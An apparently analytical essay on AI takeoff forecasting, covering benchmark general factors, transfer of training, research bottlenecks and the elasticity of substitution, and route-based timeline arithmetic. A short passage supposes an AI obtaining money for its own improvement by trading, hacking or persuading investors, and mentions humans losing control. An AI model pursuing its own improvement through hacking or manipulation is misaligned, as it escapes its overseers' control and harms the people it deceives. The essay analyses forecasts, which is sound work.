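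The pattern could also come from disturbances during testing rather than from the structure of intelligence. A pupil who has flu or doesn't care about the result will score badly on every test. Such pupils end up among the low scorers, where their uniformly poor results raise the correlations between tests. A simulation in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance* (Sorjonen and Melin, 2020) showed that such disturbances are enough to imitate Spearman's law.

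Spearman's law probably describes a real but moderate effect. Abilities still correlate positively among the high scorers in these studies, so nothing suggests that the general factor vanishes near the top of the human range. What happens far above that range is unknown. The law also has no direct bearing on σ, because capabilities that are uncorrelated across people can still be excellent substitutes. A quiz team may make up for weak geography with strong history whether or not the two are correlated in the population. The law is mainly evidence against the idea that a shared cause would keep raising all capabilities equally, and much weaker evidence against substitution.

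### Does practising one skill improve others?

Sala and Gobet (2017) acknowledge in *Does Far Transfer Exist?* that chess masters and expert musicians are, on average, more intelligent than the general population. Chess may make people more intelligent, or intelligent people may be more likely to take up chess and keep at it. Researchers have tested the first explanation by teaching chess to some children and not to others.

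Near transfer occurs between closely related skills, such as algebra and geometry, and far transfer between loosely related ones, such as algebra and Chinese. Only far transfer would resemble the general improvement that matters for takeoff. *Cognitive Training* (Gobet and Sala, 2022) brought together meta-analyses of several kinds of training, covering 21,968 participants in total. Each effect is the difference between the trained and untrained groups' scores in standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. An effect of 0.13 would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 55th.

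| Training | Far transfer, all studies | Far transfer, best-controlled studies |
|---|---|---|
| Chess (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Music (children) | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| Working memory (children) | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Working memory (adults) | 0.12 | 0.00 |

The last column includes only studies with an active control group, in which the other participants also did something new and engaging. Children who get a chess teacher may try harder at everything for a while, and an active control group removes this effect. The figures also correct for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favor positive results. Only three chess samples had such a control group, so the evidence for chess is thin, but there is more for music and memory training.

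Near transfer remained after these corrections. People who practise a memory task do get better at similar memory tasks. The psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed long ago that a skill carries over only to the extent that two activities have elements in common. *Does chess instruction improve mathematical problem-solving ability?* applies this explanation to chess, which shares few elements with arithmetic.

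Some researchers are more hopeful about cognitive training. *Training Willpower* counts 16 meta-analyses of it, of which ten found near transfer and four found far transfer. Gobet and Sala found almost no variation between programmes beyond what chance would produce, which is evidence against the idea that the average hides some programmes that work. By chance, about one study in twenty will report a significant benefit from training that does nothing. A single large result can also shift an average. In *Cognitive transfer and durability of computerised cognitive training in older adults*, the average far-transfer effect across eight trials with mildly impaired patients was 0.23, with an uncertainty range of −0.35 to 0.81. One of those trials had reported an effect of 1.97, while most of the others were close to zero.

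For people, then, practising one skill is a poor way to improve unrelated ones. This is fairly strong evidence against the version of the path-of-least-resistance argument in which developers train the easiest capability and the others improve by themselves. It is weaker evidence about other versions, because the trials did not test whether one skill can stand in for another. Nobody asked the children to use chess to do mathematics.

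The trials also changed what people had practised without changing their brains much. Yudkowsky's example of humans learning law and calculus with brains that evolved for other purposes is about a change in the brain itself. The equivalent in AI would be a better learning method or a larger model, which might raise many capabilities at once even if extra training on mathematics did not.

### The general factor in AI systems

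Researchers can apply the same statistics to AI by treating each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of questions or tasks, as a test. In an early study of this kind from 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 language models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73 between scores on different tests.

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, used the July 2026 public leaderboard from the firm Artificial Analysis. Only 96 entries had scores on all 12 chosen benchmarks, and some of these were the same model run at different effort levels. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also took its data from Artificial Analysis, so the two studies are not independent. Krakauer instead collected published scores for models released between 2019 and 2025.

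| Study | Models or settings | Benchmarks | Variation that the first factor or component explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

*Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) found that the first component explained almost 70% of the variation in another set of scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found that it explained about half of the variation in the data behind Epoch's index of 39 benchmarks. Among people, the first component usually explains between 40% and 60% of the variation.

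These percentages depend partly on how many tests there are. With five unrelated tests, the first component would still explain at least 20% of the variation, while with 39 it might explain only a few per cent. Epoch AI also had to estimate many missing scores. The studies use different methods too, and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that principal components include the errors specific to each test in their estimates of capability, while factor models separate those errors out. Even so, all of these studies find one dominant dimension, and it looks stronger in models than in people.

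Researchers agree less on whether there are other factors beneath the general one. Earlier researchers found three factors among 29 models and eight among 60, and Zhu points out that the number depends on the statistical rule for deciding which factors to keep. *ADELE technical blog* adds that psychologists spent decades assembling tests that cover most of human intelligence, while AI researchers have no comparable set. Analyzing test scores can't reveal a kind of ability that none of the tests measure.

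Zhu also tested whether benchmarks that imitate paid work, such as handling a bank's customers, measure something different from what academic questions measure. They did not, by the rule he had set in advance. He then tried to predict a model's score on each of these benchmarks from the other 11. A single average of the others explained 77% of the variation, and three factors explained 81%. The single average did better under another family of statistical methods. A forecaster who knows a model's general level can therefore predict most of its results, though some patterns remain that the general level doesn't explain.

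### Why do the scores rise together?

Children's height and vocabulary correlate strongly between the ages of 4 and 14, because older children are taller and know more words. Release date has a similar effect on AI benchmark scores, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 on almost anything. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, nearly as high for benchmarks on different subjects (0.68) as for those on the same subject (0.79). It warns that a wide range of release dates inflates such figures.

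When Krakauer removed the time trend from each benchmark and repeated the analysis, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu made a similar adjustment, and his first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few models the true effect could be anywhere from nothing to about twice that. So time explains part of the pattern, but a good deal remains. Money may explain some of the rest, because a model from a company with vast computing power tends to beat one released the same week by a small company, whatever the test.

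Epoch AI describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks. Developers can only raise or lower that ability, which makes the model better or worse at everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability requires separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things.

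In AI, capabilities have sometimes risen separately and sometimes together. AlphaGo, the program that defeated the best human players of the board game Go, was trained only on Go and could do nothing else, however strong its play became. Language models learned to predict the next word in a vast mixture of web text, and this made them better than specialised programs at many language tasks at once. But web text contains examples of many kinds of work, so this doesn't show that learning transferred to tasks unrelated to the training.

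A second component in Epoch AI's data gives slight support to the contingent view. It separates models that are good at operating computers (tested by OSWorld) and carrying out long tasks from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics (tested by FrontierMath Tier 4). The five models at the computer-use end were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models at that time did not become exceptional at mathematics as a by-product. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI considers the money that developers spend on specialised training data to be better evidence. Even that evidence is indirect, since such data might improve other abilities too.

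Krakauer also sees signs of specialisation. After he removed the first component from the scores on five benchmarks, the ten correlations between the remaining scores averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. He took this to mean that general ability had been hiding trade-offs. But when all five tests count about equally towards a component, subtracting it leaves scores that nearly cancel out within each model, which makes the average correlation about −0.25 even if there are no trade-offs. The way the tests grouped is more informative than the negative correlations. Simple arithmetic problems grouped with short programming tasks, and competition mathematics grouped with difficult science questions.

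He also reports that the first component explained 92% of the variation among models from the year to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later ones. This decline resembles Spearman's law but is weak evidence for it, because the three groups contained only eight, seven and four models. With four models, the first component must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are pure noise. By then the best models were also close to full marks on some of the tests, so the small differences left between them were partly luck. In Zhu's much larger set from July 2026, the first component still explained 79% of the variation, so there is little sign that the general factor is disappearing as models improve.

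An experiment could show more clearly than any leaderboard whether capabilities rise together because improving one improves the others, or only because models are usually trained on all of them at once. Researchers would take two copies of the same model and train one on mathematics alone. They would train the other for the same amount on its usual mixture of text, to control for the effect of extra training. If the first copy improved more than the second in writing and planning as well as mathematics, then training on mathematics would be a way to improve the other capabilities. If it improved more only in mathematics, forecasters would have to estimate separately what it would take to improve each of the others.

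In the deep world, the conclusion of the path-of-least-resistance argument holds because one trend is enough for a forecast, but there are no separate routes to compare. In the contingent world, the easiest capability can improve quickly while the others stay where they were, unless it can do their work or build them.

### How uneven are the best models?

By contrast, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that skill at one task often predicts a person's skill at similar tasks, but not an AI system's. AI can solve advanced mathematics problems and then fail at ones for primary-school children. One of her examples is a word problem that asks how many kiwis Oliver picked over three days and mentions that five of them were rather small. Researchers at Apple reported in 2025 that irrelevant details like this made every model they tested perform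 substantially worse. Mitchell also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that such models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

This is consistent with the finding that one factor explains most benchmark scores, because factor analysis compares models with one another. Analysts usually first rescale every benchmark to the same average, which removes any weakness that all models share. Suppose three models score 60, 70 and 80 on a mathematics test, and 2, 4 and 6 on a puzzle test that nearly all people pass. The correlation between the two tests is a perfect 1, although every model is far better at mathematics than at puzzles. A general factor therefore means that the better models tend to be better at everything, not that a model's abilities are at similar levels.

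Mitchell's criticism of benchmarks also applies to the general factor. Some models were trained on test questions or very similar ones. GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended and much worse on later ones. If a developer's training data included questions from many benchmarks, its model would do well on all of them, and an analyst would count this as general capability.

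The leading models have improved a great deal since her examples. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, solved 97.6% of the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The best score in July 2025 was about 5%, on an earlier version of the problem set. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Astra, run with the foundation's standard software, scored 62.7% on a test of unfamiliar games, all of which people can solve.

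Astra's score is a third lower on the games than on the mathematics problems, but this doesn't mean it is a third worse at games. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is not 50% better at maths than someone who scores 4, and percentages from two different tests are even harder to compare. It is better to compare Astra with people. Very few people could solve the mathematics problems, whereas people can solve all of the games, so on this evidence Astra's profile is still uneven in a way that no person's is.

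But the gap depended heavily on the software. With a version that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context, Astra scored 99.9% on the same games on the same day, so a tool made up for nearly all of the weakness. This gives some support to the view that AI will get around its deficiencies. However, OpenAI designed the tool, so the result does not show that one of Astra's own capabilities replaced another.

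The usual reply to Mitchell is that such gaps close quickly, as Philosophical Multicore argued from the past five years. Results on the unfamiliar games support this reply. When the test came out in March 2026, no leading model scored more than about half a per cent. Six months later, Astra reached 62.7% with the standard software.

How the gap closed matters more for the argument about takeoff. If models got better at the games because their general capability rose, other weaknesses should shrink in the same way without much targeted work. If developers trained their models on large numbers of similar games, each further weakness will need its own training effort, and fast progress will last only as long as companies can pay for it. Epoch AI suggests testing models on something unusual and checking whether the results follow general capability. But outsiders don't know what the models saw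 in training, so they can't be sure what counts as unusual. Developers also notice tests on which the best models do badly, so those tests may not stay unusual for long.

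## What happens if some capability or input cannot be replaced?

AI companies can close many gaps in their models' abilities if they spend enough, but the rival to the path-of-least-resistance argument is about the gaps they can't close. If better AI requires several inputs and one of them can't be replaced, that input eventually limits how fast AI progresses, however quickly the others improve.

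### The weakest-link argument

The philosopher Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that a single bottleneck is enough to slow growth. He borrows an example from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If designers can speed up the processes that do nine-tenths of an algorithm's work but not the rest, the algorithm can become at most ten times faster.

AI research is also a chain of steps. Someone chooses a question, writes code, runs an experiment and judges the result. Here is a made-up project that takes ten weeks at first.

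| Weeks spent on | At first | Coding 100 times faster | All thinking 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a question | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Writing code | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Running the experiment | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Judging the result | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 10 | 5.05 | 3.07 |

Once coding is a hundred times faster, making it another hundred times faster would save only about two working hours. Even if AI speeds up all of the thinking, the project takes three weeks because the experiment takes that long. The researchers could work on several projects at once, but if the projects share the same computers, each experiment has to wait longer to run.

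Progress can continue despite a bottleneck. Even if a bottleneck limited research to ten times its current speed, a decade of work would fit into a year. The scarce input may also be growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the total supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, so research that depended only on computing power could still speed up a great deal.

The weakest-link argument also assumes that every route depends on the same scarce input. If one route requires enormous experiments and another requires rare data, each has a bottleneck, but developers can choose the less constrained route.

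### Does every route depend on prediction?

Benthall (2015), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, proposes that every route depends on prediction. To persuade people or break into computers, an AI has to predict how they will respond, and to redesign itself, it has to predict which changes will help. He argues that if prediction is very hard to improve, an AI cannot set off an intelligence explosion by itself.

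He models an ideal predictor with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence. Suppose an AI assigns a new training method a 10% chance of working, then gets a test result that is twice as likely if the method works as if it doesn't. It should raise its estimate to about 18%. A faster computer would reach 18% sooner, but it wouldn't get a better estimate from the same test.

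In this model, an AI can predict better in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until it makes no errors, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. A more accurate starting belief than the 10% would also help, but Benthall holds that the AI can't improve this belief intelligently by itself, because the starting belief is by definition whatever it has not learned from data. The fourth way is to get better data, which has no such limit. But collecting data means dealing with the outside world, and how hard that is depends on the environment.

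Benthall also shows that an AI's growth depends heavily on whether improvement gets harder. If the AI's effort grows in proportion to its intelligence while recalcitrance (the difficulty of improving it further) stays constant, its intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also grows in proportion to intelligence, the AI eventually gains only a fixed amount of intelligence each year. He concedes that none of this is decisive.

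Benthall presented the paper on the forum LessWrong, in a post also called *Don't Fear the Reaper*. One commenter replied that a limit on self-improvement doesn't matter if it is far above the human level. Another said that recalcitrance would have to rise at least in proportion to intelligence in the range that matters, and that Benthall had given little support for this. The same commenter thought that Bayes' rule leaves out most of the skill in reasoning, which is finding good approximations when memory and data are short, and that an AI could get better at this.

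Progress since then supports the first of these replies. According to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. The calculation itself therefore had much room for improvement. But researchers found many of these algorithms by running experiments, which in Benthall's terms is collecting data.

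A third commenter counted about 30 places where an AI could improve itself and assumed a fivefold gain at each, which would multiply to a gain of nearly 10²¹. Multiplying the gains assumes that none of the 30 limits the others. If the weakest one limits overall performance, a fivefold gain at all 30 would improve overall performance only fivefold.

Data is the most plausible bottleneck of Benthall's four. The commenter who criticised his use of Bayes' rule agreed that strict limits on data would probably slow an explosion, but thought that an AI with internet access would have far more data than it could process in a reasonable time. This is a good answer for subjects people have written about at length, but the internet doesn't contain the results of experiments nobody has run.

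### How much could extra thinking speed up research?

AI experiments need computing power, which many sceptics consider the real bottleneck. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) states their argument with the constant-elasticity formula, giving equal weight to thinking and computing power. If thinking grows without limit while computing power stays the same, research can go at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)) times as fast as today.

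| σ | Highest possible speed of research |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | 102 times |
| 0.91 | 1,024 times |
| 1 | no limit |

Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution, from American manufacturing, to argue that an explosion driven by software alone would soon fizzle out. Estimates for other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87.

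Forethought gives several reasons to expect a higher figure in AI research. The economic studies usually compare cases in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two, whereas a takeoff might change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Forethought also doubts the low ceilings. It considers it implausible that trillions of superintelligent researchers arriving tomorrow would speed up progress by less than ten times, and somewhat implausible that the speed-up would be less than thirty times.

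Forethought therefore thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This is a judgment informed by conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. Forethought adds that the exact value within this range matters little in the early stages of an explosion, but the formula supports this only while the increase in thinking is fairly small. With ten times as much thinking, research would go 3.2 times as fast if σ is 1 and 2.8 times as fast if it is 0.83. With a thousand times as much, the figures are 32 and 10, and with 100,000 times as much, 316 and 20.

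The formula can also give absurd results when extrapolated this far. For a company with today's computers but only one part-time researcher, an economist who weighted computers and researchers equally and used a σ of 0.71 would conclude that no amount of hiring could make progress more than six times as fast. A defender of the formula can answer that equal weights would be wrong for this company, since it would have no use for more computers. Real AI companies pay very high prices for both researchers and chips, which suggests that neither is a hard bottleneck yet. This supports using the formula to describe the present, but it gives no reason to trust the ceiling the formula predicts for a world with a million times as much thinking.

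### Why the estimates of σ conflict

Economists can estimate σ for AI research from what companies buy. When computing power becomes cheaper relative to researchers' wages, a company should buy more of it per researcher, and much more if computing power is a good substitute for researchers. In this method, σ is the percentage by which computing power per researcher rises when wages go up 1% relative to the price of computing.

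In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) applied this method to 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They took staff numbers from the data provider PitchBook and the price of computing from chip rental rates. Wages came from financial statements where these existed, and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements.

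They got two contradictory answers. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so computing power and researchers looked like good substitutes. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at the size of its largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace such experiments at all.

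The same purchases can lead to either result, depending on how they are measured. Suppose computing power becomes ten times cheaper while the largest models come to need a thousand times as much of it, so a full-size experiment costs a hundred times more. If we measure a company's purchases in raw computing power, the price fell and the company bought vastly more, as it would with a good substitute for researchers. If we measure them in full-size experiments, the price rose steeply and the company kept paying, as it would for something researchers cannot replace.

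Whitfill and Wu checked both answers in several ways.

| Data or method | σ, raw computing power | σ, full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The paper describes the results as similar throughout. That description is fair for the last column, but one of the checks on raw computing power puts σ below 1, on the other side of the threshold. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also too uncertain to rule out a value below 1.

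Whitfill and Wu assume that AI can already replace human researchers completely and that the supply of computing power is fixed. Under these assumptions, if σ is above 1, better software alone could cause an explosion, provided that ideas don't become harder to find too quickly. If σ is below 1, an explosion would require improvements to become so much easier to find that even a fixed team of people would make progress at an accelerating rate. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

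The data are weakest on research computing. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models, a ratio that the news site The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which 90% of R&D computing went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. The ratio's size wouldn't affect the results if it stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. A constant ratio also means that the number of full-size experiments a company can run never changes, so in their second estimate Whitfill and Wu assumed something they should have measured. Both also co-wrote the later paper with Cunningham, which calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

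Forethought objects on historical grounds to treating full-size experiments as the bottleneck. Over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power for AI, so the number of full-size experiments the world could run has fallen. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it did not. A steep rise in the number of researchers over the same years may have made up for the lost experiments, but that would mean researchers can partly replace experiments, so σ is not zero.

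### A bottleneck that shrinks

In these models, the bottleneck is always the same input. In Tadepalli's model of research tasks, the bottleneck can shrink because AI takes over more of the tasks that previously only people could do. The next table applies his formula, with his σ of 0.61 between tasks, to 100 human researchers. It shows how many researchers without AI would do as much as those 100 do with AI.

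| Share of tasks that AI can do | AI labour worth 900 researchers | AI labour worth 9,000 | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 420 | 540 | 590 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 6,400 | 37,000 |
| 99% | 1,000 | 9,100 | 13 million |

When AI can do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour adds little because people still have to do the rest. Raising the automated share from 90% to 99% adds nothing if AI labour is equivalent to 900 researchers, because the same computers have to cover more tasks.

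With a fixed number of people and computers, research can keep accelerating only if each doubling of total past research effort more than doubles both the amount of AI labour that the computers supply and the ceiling in the right-hand column. The amount of AI labour depends on how efficiently AI runs, and the ceiling rises as AI learns to do more tasks.

Tadepalli estimates the first quantity from the falling cost of reaching a given level of performance. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, so doubling research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, which is barely enough.

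For the second quantity, he uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. He assumes that AI can do every research task up to a certain length and none beyond it. He calculates from the lengths of METR's test tasks that each doubling of this limit automates about 60% of the work that still requires people. He attributes a little under half of the growth in task length to better software and the rest to more computing power. On these figures, each doubling of research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold, which is far more than enough.

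Both figures are very uncertain. In simulations that varied the inputs, efficiency was the tighter limit 80% of the time. Not knowing how fast efficiency improves accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion would happen, more than any other input.

AI never automates all of research in this model, but the ceiling could rise fast enough even with no substitution between tasks. With σ at zero and his other central estimates unchanged, each doubling of research effort would raise the ceiling about 2.5-fold.

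But the share of tasks left to people shrinks steadily only because he assumes that the length of a task determines whether AI can do it. If AI could work on its own for months but remained bad at choosing worthwhile questions, the share would stop shrinking and the ceiling would become permanent. The model's computers also run only the AI researchers, not experiments, so it can't show whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would stop an explosion. But it may underestimate the effect of AI that chooses research questions better than any person, because the model includes this only as extra efficiency.

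### How strong is the feedback now?

Cunningham and colleagues instead look at how much faster research goes when AI gets better. That is enough to tell whether AI progress currently sustains its own acceleration, even without knowing which input is scarce. They compare an actual figure of about 9% with a threshold of 15%, which comes from the following chain of effects.

Judging by the effect of extra training compute, a 2.7-fold gain in training efficiency raises the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. If each point adds about 15% to research productivity, compounding continuously, 6.5 points make research about 2.7 times as productive. Efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so a 2.7-fold increase in effort should produce roughly another 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. The cycle then sustains itself. At 9% per point, research becomes only 1.8 times as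 productive, and each round of gains is smaller than the last.

They also suggest calculating this effect from company budgets. One point on the index adds between 0.15% and 0.3% to research effort for every 1% of R&D spending that goes to running AI researchers. To reach the threshold, companies would need to spend about half of their R&D budget this way if the higher figure is right, and even the whole budget would fall slightly short if the lower one is. No company publishes this share, but it may be rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

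Reports from inside AI companies suggest that coding has sped up more than research as a whole. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. People report smaller productivity gains, of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and roughly 4 times in Anthropic's document on its Claude Mythos Preview model. Making coding alone eight times as fast would double overall productivity if coding had taken up 57% of working time, and quadruple it if coding had taken up 86%. This comparison is rough, because lines of code don't measure useful work and METR surveyed a different group of people.

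Uneven results on tests of AI research support the same conclusion. AI models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. Some of the easier improvements also have low limits. For example, software that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

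They therefore think AI progress is likely to come in spurts. It would speed up while AI improves the parts it is good at, slow down when the other parts become the bottleneck, and speed up again if AI learns to help with those. A forecaster who saw only the first speedup, or only the slowdown after it, would expect that phase to last.

### Can people reorganise the work?

The weakest-link argument assumes that people keep doing research the same way when one input is scarce. Forethought replies that they would reorganise the work to use less of it. It cites the economist Charles Jones, who suggested that a sudden increase in workers achieves little at first because there aren't enough machines for them, but achieves more once firms invent methods that suit the new mix of workers and machines. In economic terms, σ is higher in the long run than in the short run.

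In AI research, the new methods might include running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping failures early. Suppose each experiment in the ten-week project takes 21 days, and nine out of ten ideas fail. If a careful researcher can recognise all the failures after two days, the average experiment takes 3.9 days. The same computers can then test more than five times as many ideas.

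Forethought also argues that AI progress depends on the "strongest link" rather than the weakest, since only one way of improving AI has to work and some ways may need few large experiments. AI that thinks very quickly might reorganise its research in days or weeks, whereas companies took years to reorganise their factories.

However, finding a better method may also take experiments. To learn which early signs reliably predict failure, researchers have to run some unpromising experiments to the end. They also have to find out which small-scale results will hold at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 work Tadepalli uses, retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but only about 2.6-fold of it was independent of scale. An experiment at one small size would have missed most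 of this gain, though a series of increasingly large ones might have revealed a trend.

In principle, vast numbers of AI systems could do the arithmetic of an experiment by reasoning through each step, just as a person can imitate a computer with pencil and paper. Forethought mentions this extreme case but acknowledges that it would be impractical. The AI systems would themselves run on computers and use far more computing power than running the experiment directly.

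Companies can also buy more of whatever is scarce. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and Cunningham and colleagues say such loops are already operating. But they expect these loops to be slower than algorithmic improvement. The loops are therefore more relevant to a takeoff that lasts years than to one that lasts weeks.

After accounting for the bottlenecks, Forethought estimates a 10–40% chance that software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

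An experiment could replace some of this guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies randomly give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper version would vary the amount of AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling either one alone achieved almost nothing but doubling both achieved a lot, researchers and computing power would be strong complements.

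## When may a forecaster consider only the easiest route?

A forecaster may consider only the easiest route when any one route is enough to bring about the event. For example, an AI looking for money to pay for its own improvement could get it by trading, hacking or persuading investors, so a bottleneck in one of these need not delay it. But AI that can do every job must have every capability those jobs require, so one missing capability is enough to delay it.

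When forecasting an event that any one of several routes could bring about, the easiest route matters most. If the event instead has several requirements that must all be met, the hardest one matters most, unless another capability can replace it.

People use the word "timelines" for both kinds. Thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time* lists several events they may have in mind, such as AI taking over AI R&D, or the point after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. AI could take over AI R&D while still unable to run a hospital. People might also lose control in any of several ways, so they could lose it long before AI can do every job.

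### How far apart the dates can be

Suppose three independent routes each have an exponentially distributed waiting time with an average of 10 years, so a route's chance of succeeding in the coming year stays the same however long people have worked on it. With three routes open, a success is three times as likely at any moment as with one, so the first comes after 10/3, or about 3.3, years on average. With two routes left, the next success takes another 5 years on average, and the last takes 10 more. All three routes have succeeded after an average of about 18.3 years.

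The gap is wider when the routes differ in difficulty.

| Average wait for each route | First to arrive | Last to arrive |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 10 and 10 years | 3.3 years | 18.3 years |
| 5, 10 and 40 years | 3.1 years | 42.3 years |

In the second row, a forecaster who considered only the easiest route would expect an any-one event after 5 years, about two years too late. For an all-needed event, the forecast would be wrong by nearly four decades if it considered only the easiest route, and by about two years if it considered only the hardest. Considering one route is therefore a reasonable shortcut if that route is very different from the rest and is the right one for the event, which is the easiest route for an any-one event and the hardest for an all-needed event.

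The same difference appears in the chances of success by a fixed date. If each of three independent routes has a 30% chance of succeeding by then, the chance that all three fail is 0.7³, or 34.3%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 65.7%. The chance that all three succeed is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

### Routes that depend on one another

Both figures change if the routes share a requirement. Suppose all three routes need a new kind of chip, which has a 50% chance of being ready in time. Each route has a 60% chance of success if the chip is ready and no chance otherwise, so each still has a 30% chance overall.

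| How the routes are related | At least one succeeds | All three succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 65.7% | 2.7% |
| All need the chip | 46.8% | 10.8% |
| Succeed or fail together | 30% | 30% |

A forecaster who treats dependent routes as independent therefore overstates the chance of an any-one event, and the error grows with the number of routes. With ten independent routes at 30% each, at least one success is about 97% likely. If they all need the chip, the chance cannot exceed 50%, however many routes the forecaster adds. The forecaster will also expect the first success too early. If the chip takes 5 years on average and each of three routes then takes another 5, each route averages 10 years. The first success comes after 6.7 years on average, compared with 3.3 years if the routes were independent.

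Sceptics can make the opposite mistake when an outcome requires every one of several things to happen. Someone who divides a job into fifty skills, gives AI a 95% chance of learning each one, and treats those chances as independent will calculate only an 8% chance that it learns them all. Scores on different AI benchmarks mostly rise together, so the true chance is probably much higher.

Routes can also be mutually exclusive. If at most one of three learning methods can work, and each has a 30% chance of working, the chance that one of them works is 90%. But AI routes seem more often to share a need for money, chips or data, which weakens the easiest-route argument.

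### How substitution can turn one kind of event into the other

Most interesting events need several things, and there is more than one way to supply each. Suppose an event needs writing, proof and planning, and developers have a 30% chance of achieving each one directly by some date. If the chances are independent, developers have a 2.7% chance of achieving all three directly.

If each capability has its own possible substitute, which also has an independent 30% chance of working, each need is met with a probability of 51%, and all three with a probability of 13.3%. If a single substitute with the same 30% chance could meet all three needs, the probability of meeting them all would be 31.9%, mostly because that substitute would be enough on its own.

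This is why the path-of-least-resistance argument matters for all-needed events. AI research is the usual candidate for a capability that could substitute for all the others, but a single capability it can't build would make the event all-needed again.

### Models that put every system on one scale

Many forecasts measure one quantity in place of a variety of capabilities. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Tom Davidson's report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, uses effective compute. This is the computing power used to train a system, adjusted for the quality of its algorithms. If better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given result, effective compute doubles.

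Davidson asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was that training the second kind of AI would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as the first. If effective compute grew a little more than threefold a year, this would take 8 years. Once he allowed for AI speeding up research and attracting investment, his best guess fell to about 5 years. The median over the whole range of inputs was about 3 years, with an 80% range from about 10 months to more than 12 years.

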